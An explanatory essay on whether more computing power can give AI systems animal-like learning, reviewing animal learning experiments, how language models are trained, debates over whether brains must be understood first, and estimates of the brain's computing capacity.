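# Can More Computing Power Give Machines Animal-Like Learning, or Is a Different Route Needed?

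## What animals do when they learn, and what computers do

Learning is a lasting change in an animal's or machine's behavior that results from experience. Psychologists have studied it in animals for more than a century. Engineers began to build machines that learn in the 1950s, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a program that adjusted the strength of the connections between simple units as it received examples. Today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems descend from the perceptron. For years developers improved them chiefly by making them larger and training them with more data and more compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Researchers measure compute in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers.

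Rats and monkeys can learn from little experience, keep learning all their lives, and cope with situations nobody prepared them for. AI systems mostly do not learn this way, even though they now write software and pass professional exams. It is an open question whether more compute will give machines these abilities or whether they need a different kind of design, perhaps one that requires a better understanding of brains. The question is hard partly because "animal-like learning" and "more compute" can each mean several things, and the answer depends on which meaning is used.

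### Three findings from the animal laboratory

An animal that falls ill after eating something new will often refuse that food from then on, and one bad meal can be enough. Psychologists call this conditioned taste aversion. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) let mice drink grape Kool-Aid and thirty minutes later injected them with lithium chloride, which made them sick. When the mice could choose between the flavour and water two days later, those that had first tasted the flavour on the day of the injection strongly avoided it, while those that had drunk it without harm on four earlier days still preferred it to water.

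The half-hour gap is a puzzle because the taste has gone by the time the sickness arrives. Zimmerman and colleagues recorded single neurons in the central amygdala, a region deep in the brain, and found that 34% responded to the new flavour. These neurons fell quiet once the drinking stopped, so the brain was not simply keeping the taste active. A later sickness signal from the hindbrain made them fire again, and those that fired most strongly responded more to the flavour days afterwards. In rats the gap can be much longer. *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association* reports that rats developed an aversion to saccharin when illness followed the taste by up to eight hours, but not by twenty. Eelen (2018), in *Classical Conditioning*, mentions a record of 24 hours.

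Eelen also describes the experiment that made the effect famous. In the 1960s John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats salty water from a tube that set off a light and a noise at every touch. Some of the rats then became ill from X-rays or lithium chloride, and others got an electric shock two seconds after drinking. Garcia and Koelling later tested the taste separately from the light and noise. Although all the rats had met the same cues, those that had been ill avoided the taste and ignored the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the opposite. The usual explanation is that rats are born ready to connect tastes with illness, and sights and sounds with pain. A structure or bias that a learner has before any experience is called an innate prior.

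The original paper's methods were weak, as Eelen concedes, but independent experiments have reproduced the effect many times. *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* describes it in snails, so this kind of learning does not require a large brain. It can also identify the wrong cause. Eelen retells a story about the psychologist Martin Seligman, who fell ill after a dinner with béarnaise sauce and could not stand the sauce from then on, even though he found out that he had caught the flu.

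Taste aversion involves a powerful punishment, but Edward Tolman studied what rats learn in mazes when little is at stake. Rats that have wandered through a maze with no food in it learn the way to food faster once food appears, so they must have learned something about the layout without a reward. This is called latent learning, and it conflicted with the view of most of Tolman's contemporaries that animals learn only links between stimuli and responses. According to *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, latent learning appeared whatever the structure of the maze, even where doors kept the rats from retracing their steps. But later learning differed between rats that had explored the maze and rats that had only got used to confinement.

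Tolman went further and argued that rats carry a "cognitive map", an internal representation of places and how they relate to each other. In his Sunburst maze, an experiment separate from the work on latent learning, he blocked a familiar roundabout route and offered the rats a fan of new paths; 19 of 53 took the one that led straight to where the food had been. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected 47 experiments with this design and found shortcut-taking above chance in only 17% of them. It is well supported that rats learn a maze without reward, but this evidence gives much less support to the claim that they can work out a new route across it.

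Harry Harlow's monkeys are the standard example of learning to learn. Harlow gave them a long series of small puzzles, each with two objects, one of which always earned a reward. A monkey could only guess on the first trial of each puzzle, but it could get every later trial right by staying with the first object if it was rewarded and switching if it was not. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews this work and the two decades of research that followed. On the second trial, the monkeys were right 52% of the time in the first 8 puzzles, barely better than chance, and more than 90% of the time in the last 112 of the 344 puzzles. Harlow called this new ability a learning set.

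Variety seems to have been important. In one experiment that Medin cites, monkeys given 2,000 trials with just six discriminations did no better at new puzzles than monkeys without that training. Some of the skill carried over from patterns to objects, and a little from sight to touch. Other monkeys, trained extensively on 72 pairs of objects, still chose correctly about 90% of the time after gaps of 30 to 210 days, although Harlow doubted that his own monkeys would remember individual puzzles. Medin thinks that expectations of reward spreading from one puzzle to the next would explain the results, without the monkeys having to grasp any abstract rule.

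Five properties come out of these experiments, and they give "animal-like learning" a more definite meaning:

- The animal needs few trials, sometimes one. Harlow's monkeys, though, needed hundreds of puzzles before they could solve a new one so fast.
- It has no separate training phase. The rat that searches for food is still learning the maze, and nobody switches the learning off when the real work begins.
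- It retains what it has learned, in monkeys for months, while it learns other things.
- It transfers skill to problems it has not met, within limits.
- It explores without instructions. Tolman's rats did, and Harlow put some of his monkeys' errors down to the same tendency: having found the rewarded object, they tried the other one anyway.

### How a current language model learns

The AI systems in widest use are neural networks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes them as layers of simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection has a strength, its weight. The weights are adjustable numbers, and they store what training has taught the network. Training repeats one cycle a vast number of times. The network produces an output, an algorithm measures the error, and every weight moves a small step in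 the direction that would have made the error smaller:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight.

A language model's first and largest training stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and often other data. Developers then train the model further, much of it by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (a 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI) describes the current form of this training, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems or proofs. A program marks the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned the reward. The developers then freeze the weights and release the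 model.

A released model can still adapt. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can usually play it a moment later, though none of its weights have changed. This is called in-context learning, because the model uses material in its current input. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) classifies the parts of a model by how often they update. Attention, which relates the pieces of the current input to each other, updates constantly but loses everything when the session ends. The layers that hold knowledge from pretraining no longer update, and no part updates at a rate in between. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

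Developers have partial remedies. The harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, notes and memory, can save notes to a file and put them back into the input next time. This helps a great deal with facts but probably less with skills that are hard to write down. Developers can also retrain the model, but Behrouz and colleagues point out that full retraining costs too much to do often, while repeated smaller updates tend to cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills as a network learns new ones. Continual learning, which means learning during use without such losses, remains a research problem. Some experimental models do not keep their weights frozen. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a paper of the same title by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, whose model adjusts its own weights. In their test, it received a broken version and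 repaired the error, and the results improved with model size. Repairing a fault is a narrower task than learning a new skill while keeping old ones, but the test does show that weights do not have to be frozen.

Measured against the five properties, a current model learns well from few trials if the material fits into its input, and pretraining gives it a wide base for transfer. However, its training is sharply separated from its use, and it retains new lessons only through notes or retraining. Its developers pick the tasks on which it does most of its trial and error.

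### What "more compute" can mean

Suppose an office tells its AI system on Monday about a new numbering scheme for spare parts. On Tuesday, in a new session with no notes from Monday, the system uses the old numbers. Would more computing power prevent this?

More computing power might mean running the same program on a faster machine, in which case the system makes the same mistake sooner. Speed helps when a program can use extra time to improve its answers, for example by working through more intermediate steps before it replies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to computing power applied at the time of use. But no amount of speed lets the program recall Monday's conversation. Speed is also of limited use to a learner that has to wait to see the results of its actions. A mouse finds out that a drink was bad when it gets sick, and a faster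 brain would not make it sick any sooner.

More often, people mean scaling up the same training recipe, with more weights, more data and a longer run. This changes what the model can do, sometimes in ways that look new. Behrouz and colleagues recall that in-context learning first drew attention as an ability that emerged in models trained on large amounts of data. A larger model may well learn the numbering scheme from fewer examples on Monday, but it will still have forgotten it by Tuesday, because scaling up the recipe doesn't remove the step that freezes the weights.

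Compute can also be used to find new methods. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, can try thousands of designs and learning rules and keep what works. If one of those rules lets a model take in the day's lessons overnight without damage, more compute and a different design will together have solved the Tuesday problem. People who say compute will be enough and people who say a new idea is needed could both cite this outcome as proof, so we should ask which kind of compute they mean.

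### When a difference is one of kind

"Qualitatively different" also needs clarifying. A workable test uses learning curves, which plot a system's skill against the experience it has had or the compute it has used. If the method stays fixed, more experience or compute moves the system along its curve. Researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to such curves for language models. A change is qualitative if it puts the system on a new curve, where the same experience and compute yield more skill than before.

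Some new learning curves matter more than others. A method that always needs a tenth as many examples as its predecessor has better sample efficiency, meaning that it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill, but anyone with ten times the data could match it with the old method. If the old curve flattens out below the desired level of skill, or rises so slowly that the required data do not exist, only a new method can reach that level. The strong claim that machines need a different route is about these last two cases.

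Harlow's monkeys show a complication with the test. Their second-trial accuracy, plotted against the number of puzzles they had seen, follows a single curve from 52% to above 90%. Within a single puzzle, accuracy rises gradually over the trials for early puzzles and almost vertically for late ones. The monkeys' steady progress over their whole training thus moved them to a new curve within each puzzle. Pretraining does something similar for in-context learning. So quick learning on a new task does not by itself reveal a new design, and one also has to look at everything that came before.

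It is hard to compare fairly how much experience people and machines need to learn. Transformer compares the 50 supervised hours that a learner driver in Florida must log with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours comes to 1,500 miles, a ratio of over 100,000 to one. But the learner has also spent some sixteen years seeing and moving about, with a brain that evolution shaped for both, and Waymo's cars may not have needed all those miles to learn. The gap is probably still very large, though its size depends on whether one counts the learner's earlier experience and evolution.

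### Where researchers stand

According to Transformer, most leading researchers expect more data and compute to keep making models more powerful in the near term, but they disagree about whether that will be enough. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, says that larger language models will not reach human-level AI, and he is building systems around world models, which predict the consequences of actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the age of scaling is over and the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, is betting on systems that learn from their own experience without human data. He studied under Rich Sutton, who is known for the view that general methods with ample computation usually beat imitations of human thought. Yuan Cao of the start-up Unreasonable Labs wants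 to combine language models with explicit symbols and concepts that can change after training. Adam Marblestone, the neuroscience-minded head of Convergent Research, suspects that people may be better only at learning what matters in a human world, not at learning in general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

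## Must designers understand brains before they can match them?

Hassabis's one or two missing ideas could come from anywhere in science or engineering. An older argument holds that they must come from the study of brains, and that extra computing power will do little to make machines learn like animals until that study succeeds. It runs as follows:

1. Animals learn the way they do because of mechanisms in their brains.
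2. Nobody understands these mechanisms.
3. Designers cannot build what they do not understand.
4. Therefore faster computers will not give machines the learning abilities of animals.

Few people dispute the first premise, but it supports the conclusion less than it appears to. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if no other mechanism could do the same job, and that claim would need a separate argument.

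The second premise is a matter of degree. Zimmerman and colleagues identified the neurons that connect a taste with a later sickness, so neuroscientists partly understand some mechanisms, but they know much less about most behaviour. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, notes that robust links between brain measures and behaviour are still rare after nearly two centuries of work, and suggests that complexity may put some of them out of reach. In 2021, Patricia Rich and three colleagues found that inferring the mental process behind a behaviour is intractable even for a scientist with complete, error-free data, a result summarised in Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025). A problem is intractable if the work it takes grows so fast with its size that no realistic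 computer could finish the larger cases. The second premise may well stay true for a long time, so most of the argument depends on the third.

### The complexity brake

The best-known version of the argument appeared in October 2011, when Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* for Technology Review. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had predicted that superhuman machines would bring about a "singularity" by 2045. Kurzweil based this prediction on the exponential growth of technology. According to The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), he expected the 21st century to bring some 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the century's opening years.

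Allen and Greaves replied that faster hardware is useless without the right software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that designers could get this software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch, but thought all three unlikely by 2045. Brain science advances irregularly, through unpredictable discoveries. It is also slowed by what they called a complexity brake: the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be.

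*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) replied within days that duplicating a brain could get around the complexity brake, because scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had already argued that a diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats. Each side seems partly right. A simulation does not require a theory of the whole brain, but it does require knowing how each part behaves, which a scan of the part's shape does not show.

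The complexity brake is a claim about rates of progress, and the essay gives little evidence for it. AI Impacts points out that nobody had comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, so we cannot tell from slow progress towards a distant goal whether it will be reached by a given date. In a passage that Gwern reproduces, the writer Ramez Naam put numbers on a similar idea. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself (the square root of 2 is about 1.4, which is 70% of 2). But the square is an assumption, and another exponent would give a different answer.

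The part of the forecast about building from scratch has held up poorly. A year after the essay, a neural network called AlexNet made a large advance in recognising photographs, and today's language models followed within a decade or so. No comparable breakthrough in understanding brains preceded them. These systems still cannot do much of what animals can, so they do not refute the conclusion about animal-like learning, but they show that software can advance quickly even when brain science does not.

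### What follows from a small genome

In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), his reply to Allen, Kurzweil's main argument against the claim that brains are too complex to understand comes from the size of the genome. He had already used it in a 2010 dispute with the biologist PZ Myers, and the neurologist Steven Novella quotes it at length in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (NESS, 2010). The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that it could be compressed to about 50 million. Since the genome directs the building of the brain, Kurzweil argued, the brain can contain no more than about 50 million bytes of information before it interacts with its environment. He added that the brain is also repetitive. By his count, the cerebellum, which helps to control skilled movement, repeats one module of four types of neurons about ten billion times.

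Novella objects that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop, and depth perception develops only if an infant uses both eyes. Myers made a similar point about proteins, which interact in complicated ways as the brain grows. Novella also denies that the brain's modules simply repeat, because each copy has its own connections to the rest of the brain and the body, and these matter.

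The objection is right about the finished brain, but it doesn't refute all of Kurzweil's argument. An artificial system also absorbs a great deal of information from its surroundings during training, and nobody expects its designers to write that information by hand. The genome's closest counterpart in AI, if it has one, is the program that sets up and trains a network, which is tiny compared with the trained network. On this reading, the genome's small size suggests that animal learning can begin from a compact starting point, at least in a growing body that can use it.

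Designers may still be unable to find this starting point. Fifty million bytes are 400 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 400 million possible strings of that length. A short program can also be very hard to read. A designer would therefore need some way to search, or some insight into where to look.

### Natural selection and the Wright brothers

Natural selection produced every kind of animal learning described so far without understanding any of it. Some variations helped animals survive and breed, and those variations spread. Very subtle learning mechanisms can therefore arise without anyone understanding how they work, so the third premise is false in its general form.

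Defenders of the view that designers must understand brains before matching them can limit it to human designers, who do not have the hundreds of millions of years that evolution had. This is reasonable, but it changes a claim about what is possible into one about the time and resources needed, which can be reduced. We should also be careful about treating evolution's success as evidence that such a search is likely to work. Only creatures with minds can ask how minds arose, so we would see a past success however unlikely it had been.

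The difficulty of evolution's search also depends on what it had to find. Some psychologists think natural selection equipped animals with fast, ready-made strategies that fit their surroundings. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, modelled the search for such strategies and found that no algorithm can reliably solve it with reasonable resources. Ready-made strategies make thinking easy for the animal but leave evolution with the hard problem of finding them. Selecting a general ability to solve problems is tractable in their model, though they caution that other obstacles might still have prevented it. If this carries over to engineering, searching for general learning ability may be easier than searching for a large set of specialised tricks. But the model is abstract, and evolution did find some specialised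 tricks, such as rats' readiness to connect tastes with illness.

Flight is the usual example of engineers matching an animal without copying it. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with fixed wings and propellers, long before anyone could explain in detail how a bird flies. They studied birds, which gave them the idea of twisting the wings to keep the aircraft balanced. They also built a small wind tunnel and measured the forces on about two hundred model wings. So they understood a good deal about lift, though little about feathers and muscles. Their success counts against the unstated assumption that machines must use the animal's own mechanism, but it gives less support to people who hope to succeed without any understanding.

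### The recipe and the result

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton drew a similar moral from the history of AI. Researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, using what strong players knew for chess and what linguists knew about words and sounds for speech recognition. This helped at first, but general methods that could use growing computing power eventually did better. Sutton singled out search, in which a program tries many possibilities, and learning. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, and that designers should build in only methods that can discover those contents.

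This is quite strong evidence against the third premise, because the winning programs contained less of what their designers knew about the task. However, Sutton chose his cases with hindsight, and the winning methods also contained human ideas. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, notes that networks first succeeded on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, thanks to strong and well-chosen built-in biases. These convolutional networks look for the same small patterns in every part of an image. They learned what a cat looks like from examples, but someone had to realise that a cat is the same kind of thing wherever it appears in the image. The lesson is therefore compatible with the view that machines still need a new idea about learning.

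A designer can understand a neural network's learning procedure without understanding what it produces. The procedure is a rule for adjusting the network's weights, and an engineer can explain every symbol in it and write it as a short program. In a large model, the result is many billions of weights that no person chose. The engineer can say exactly why training raised a particular weight by a tiny amount, but usually not what that weight contributes when the model translates a sentence. Researchers have traced how some networks carry out particular tasks, but nobody has such an account of a whole large model.

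Even the training procedure works better than theory alone would suggest. A well-known theorem guarantees that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs, but it does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) reviews a 1992 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that training is NP-complete even for a network with two hidden units and one output unit. NP-complete problems are ones whose solutions a computer can check quickly, but for which nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case. Yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights. The proof concerns the worst cases, and engineers learned largely by trying that the cases they meet in practice are evidently easier.

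Trained networks therefore refute the third premise if it means that designers must understand the finished mechanism, but not if it means that they must understand a procedure that will produce it. Peter Denning, an American computer scientist, defends something close to the first reading. The Chinese news portal Sina (2026) reports his argument that human-level AI is unattainable because nobody can encode five kinds of tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. Sandle (2026) reviews his case in *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?* and takes its main question to be which parts of human intelligence we should not mistake for computation. But a network can learn to recognise faces from examples, without anyone encoding how people recognise them. Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle only where examples or feedback are missing too.

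Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objects more generally to building what one does not understand. *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) criticises explaining intelligence by saying that it "emerges" from many simple parts. The word fits any outcome equally well, so it gives no reason to expect intelligence in particular. *Artificial Addition* (2007) imagines engineers who want to build a calculator without knowing what addition is. Some store long lists of sums and others wait for faster computers, but all of them would do better to find out what addition is.

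Small neural networks have since learned to add from examples, so people can produce an ability without understanding how it works. This is possible because training uses errors to adjust the weights towards better answers, whereas adding parts alone gives no reason to expect improvement. Training also favours in-context learning, because a model that adapts to the beginning of a document will predict the rest of it better. Yudkowsky's objection still applies where nobody can say what in the training would favour the hoped-for ability. His later complaint, that developers grow AI systems without knowing what they have grown, is about safety, and in making it he accepts that growing them can work.

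### Are brains beyond mathematics?

The philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a much stronger claim than Allen and Greaves. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the thesis of their earlier book, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the general intelligence of a human) is mathematically impossible. They do not think that minds contain anything non-physical, and they say that their argument "is not a claim about computational speed or hardware." A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that no adequate model of a brain is obtainable, no amount of computing power will produce AGI.

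The mathematical part of their argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if the average from watching one case for long enough is the same as the average across many cases at once. In a non-ergodic example they borrow, a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. The average over many gamblers grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a gambler who starts with $100, wins once and loses once ends up with $90, because $100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = $90. Over a long series, almost everyone loses about 5% a round, while a few very lucky players pull up the average.

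Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A network's average error on its training examples reliably predicts its later error only if the later examples come from the same distribution. They argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic and keep changing, so the past never provides an adequate sample of the future. They also reject the reply, sometimes made by physicists, that a powerful enough computer could simulate a brain because brains obey physical laws. Such a simulation, they say, would need the exact state of some 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure.

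Landgrebe and Smith are right that training data give no guarantee about a changed world. But the gambling example shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, since one line of calculation gives the typical gambler's fate. They concede that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, so they need another reason why those systems resist all useful modelling, and their argument for one is weak.

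Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, takes up this gap in a review of Landgrebe and Smith's book. He separates the claim that nobody currently knows how to model such systems from the claim that nobody ever could, and finds that Landgrebe and Smith use evidence for the first claim to support the second. The halting problem is a real impossibility result, because Alan Turing proved that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. There is no such proof for brains, and Landgrebe and Smith appeal instead to the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport adds that their own examples of systems that defy exact analysis include steam engines and computers, both of which people have built.

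He also doubts that a machine would need a perfect model. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs the reasoning as a "Coping Argument". The argument is that computers cannot adequately model some complex systems, that people cope with such systems, and that a brain that was a computer could cope only by modelling them, so brains are not computers. The weak step is the claim that a computer could cope only by modelling. A machine could instead use crude rules, as a rat does when it avoids an unfamiliar food after one bout of illness. The rat has no model of toxins or of its own gut, and its rule is right often enough, though it was wrong in the case of Seligman and the béarnaise sauce.

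Landgrebe and Smith's one testable prediction is that machines will fail on sequences of text absent from their training material. Taken literally, it is already false, since current models can usually follow the rules of a newly invented card game. A weaker version, about situations that differ more deeply from anything in training, is still worth testing. They distrust the usual tests, with some reason. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test that a strong model had not solved consistently, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them and signs that models had seen some of the answers. Leaked answers raise a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers it.

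### A theorem about learning from people

Landgrebe and Smith lack a proof, but the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues offer one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024). They accept that human thought is a form of computation, but argue that engineers cannot recreate it by machine learning because finding the right program is intractable.

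They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with perfect data. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits, and each behaviour comes from a fixed set *B*. For every situation, a smaller set *B*ₛ contains the behaviours that a human might show. Dr. Ingenia draws pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution *D* and looks for a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

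The left side is the chance that the program picks a human behaviour in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. If there are eight possible behaviours and a human might show two of them, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The learning method does not have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, present or future, and knows that a suitable program exists.

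The proof works by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples with yes-or-no labels and a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that deciding between these two cases is intractable. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the examples several times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples, and keep the best. If that program beat chance, the first case would be true; otherwise, the second would be. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, contradicting Hirahara's result, so the fast method cannot exist.

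Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that differ from people in a vast number of situations, however impressive they look. They also reject "makeism", their name for the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it.

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published a reply that accepts the mathematics of intractable learning but disputes that the proof is about human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues use *D* to stand for human behaviour when they introduce the problem, but in their proof *D* can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples quickly. They have shown that no fast method can learn every such distribution, and computer scientists have known for decades that some simple-looking functions are unlearnable. The proof does not establish whether human behaviour is one of the hard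 cases.

Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to tasks other than human behaviour. The same proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, although networks have done this since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a medium grey. Human behaviour, like photographs, has a lot of structure. For example, a person who plays chess mostly makes legal moves, and a learning method with suitable biases can exploit such regularities. The theorem requires Dr. Ingenia's method to work for every distribution, which makes her task harder than the real one. It therefore does not provide the lower bound that van Rooij and colleagues claim, because that bound relies on their idealised conditions making her task easier.

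Guerzhoy is not persuaded by one possible defence of the theorem, which is that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary because a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. People who do long calculations write down the intermediate steps, and data that include these steps may be much easier to learn from. Some human behaviour cannot be predicted from examples, such as a message in a cipher with a secret key, but no one would count failing to predict it as a lack of intelligence. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn to behave like people.

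In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with language. If producing them is intractable, then either an extraordinarily unlikely event took place, or the widespread belief that NP-complete problems have no fast solution is wrong. This argument seems hasty, because natural selection had to succeed only once rather than solve a whole class of problems, and that one case may have been easy by the standards of its class. But this possibility doesn't support the case made by van Rooij and colleagues either, since engineers also need to succeed only once.

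Even if the proof were sound, the theorem would matter less for animal-like learning. It concerns Dr. Ingenia's task, which is to imitate people from records of what they do. A robot that learns to find food in a maze only has to reach the food, not match anyone's behaviour.

### What is left of the argument

A weaker version of the third premise still holds. Designers do not have to understand the mechanism they want, but they need a process that can find it and that favours it over the alternatives. Natural selection favoured animals that went on learning, because a rat that stopped learning when it left the nest would soon have gone hungry. Standard language model training applies no such pressure. The weights stay frozen in use, so training does not reward the ability to learn new things later without losing old ones. More compute would make training more effective at producing what it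 already rewards, but there is little reason to expect lifelong learning as a by-product. To get that, designers would probably have to change what training rewards or what the model can alter in itself, and they could do either without a theory of the brain.

Knowledge of brains would then be useful mainly because it shortens the search. The amygdala neurons behind taste aversion suggest a way to link an action to a delayed result, and an engineer could try it without knowing how the rest of the amygdala works. How badly designers need such hints depends on how much computing power the search would take without them. If it would take a thousand times more than anyone can afford, designers will in practice have to understand brains first, as Allen and Greaves argued, even though natural selection shows that this understanding isn't necessary in principle.

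## How much computing a brain does, and how computers compare

Whether such a search is feasible depends on how much computing a brain does, and on how much evolution did before it produced one. John von Neumann estimated the capacity of single neurons in the 1950s, and many later writers wanted to predict when computers would catch up with people. None of them could measure the brain's computing directly, because brains do not do arithmetic on stored numbers and so have no FLOP to count. Researchers instead estimate how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do the brain's job if it had the right program.

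### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the part of the nervous system that he could most easily compare with a program. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement in the image that falls on it, and robot vision programs do much the same. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, used this overlap as a conversion rate:

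1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports on one patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions per second.

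An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the least certain. Moravec scaled by volume, but by his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given him 10^12 instructions per second, a hundred times less. Neither choice is obviously right, because neurons elsewhere in the brain have different connections and do different work. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called the step a "risky extrapolation", to be used until something better came along.

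Moravec still based a bold forecast on it. In another article from 1998, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he argues that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster machines, and predicts that cheap computers would match the brain in the 2020s.

### Counting synapses

The more common method counts events at synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to each other. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels to all its outgoing synapses. The most careful version of this estimate is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. The core of it is one multiplication:

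FLOP per second = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike.

The human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith uses a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, much lower than the 100 that some earlier writers assumed. He chooses the lower rate mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. By one calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

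The last factor depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour matters. In the simplest model, an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can capture with one addition, or one FLOP. But the effect of a real spike rises and fades over some milliseconds and varies from one spike to the next, so Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP. The range therefore runs from 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP per second to 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17.

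This leaves out the computing needed for learning, which changes the synapses themselves. Carlsmith guesses that learning fits into the same range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, but counts it among the largest uncertainties in his estimate. That uncertainty matters when comparing how animals and machines learn. Nobody knows the rule by which brains adjust their synapses, so nobody can say how much computing it takes. Carlsmith points out, though, that this ignorance is not by itself a reason to expect a large number.

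Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match a human brain, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 below 10%. His confidence in the upper figure comes partly from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on about 20 watts can perform at most roughly 10^22 irreversible operations per second.

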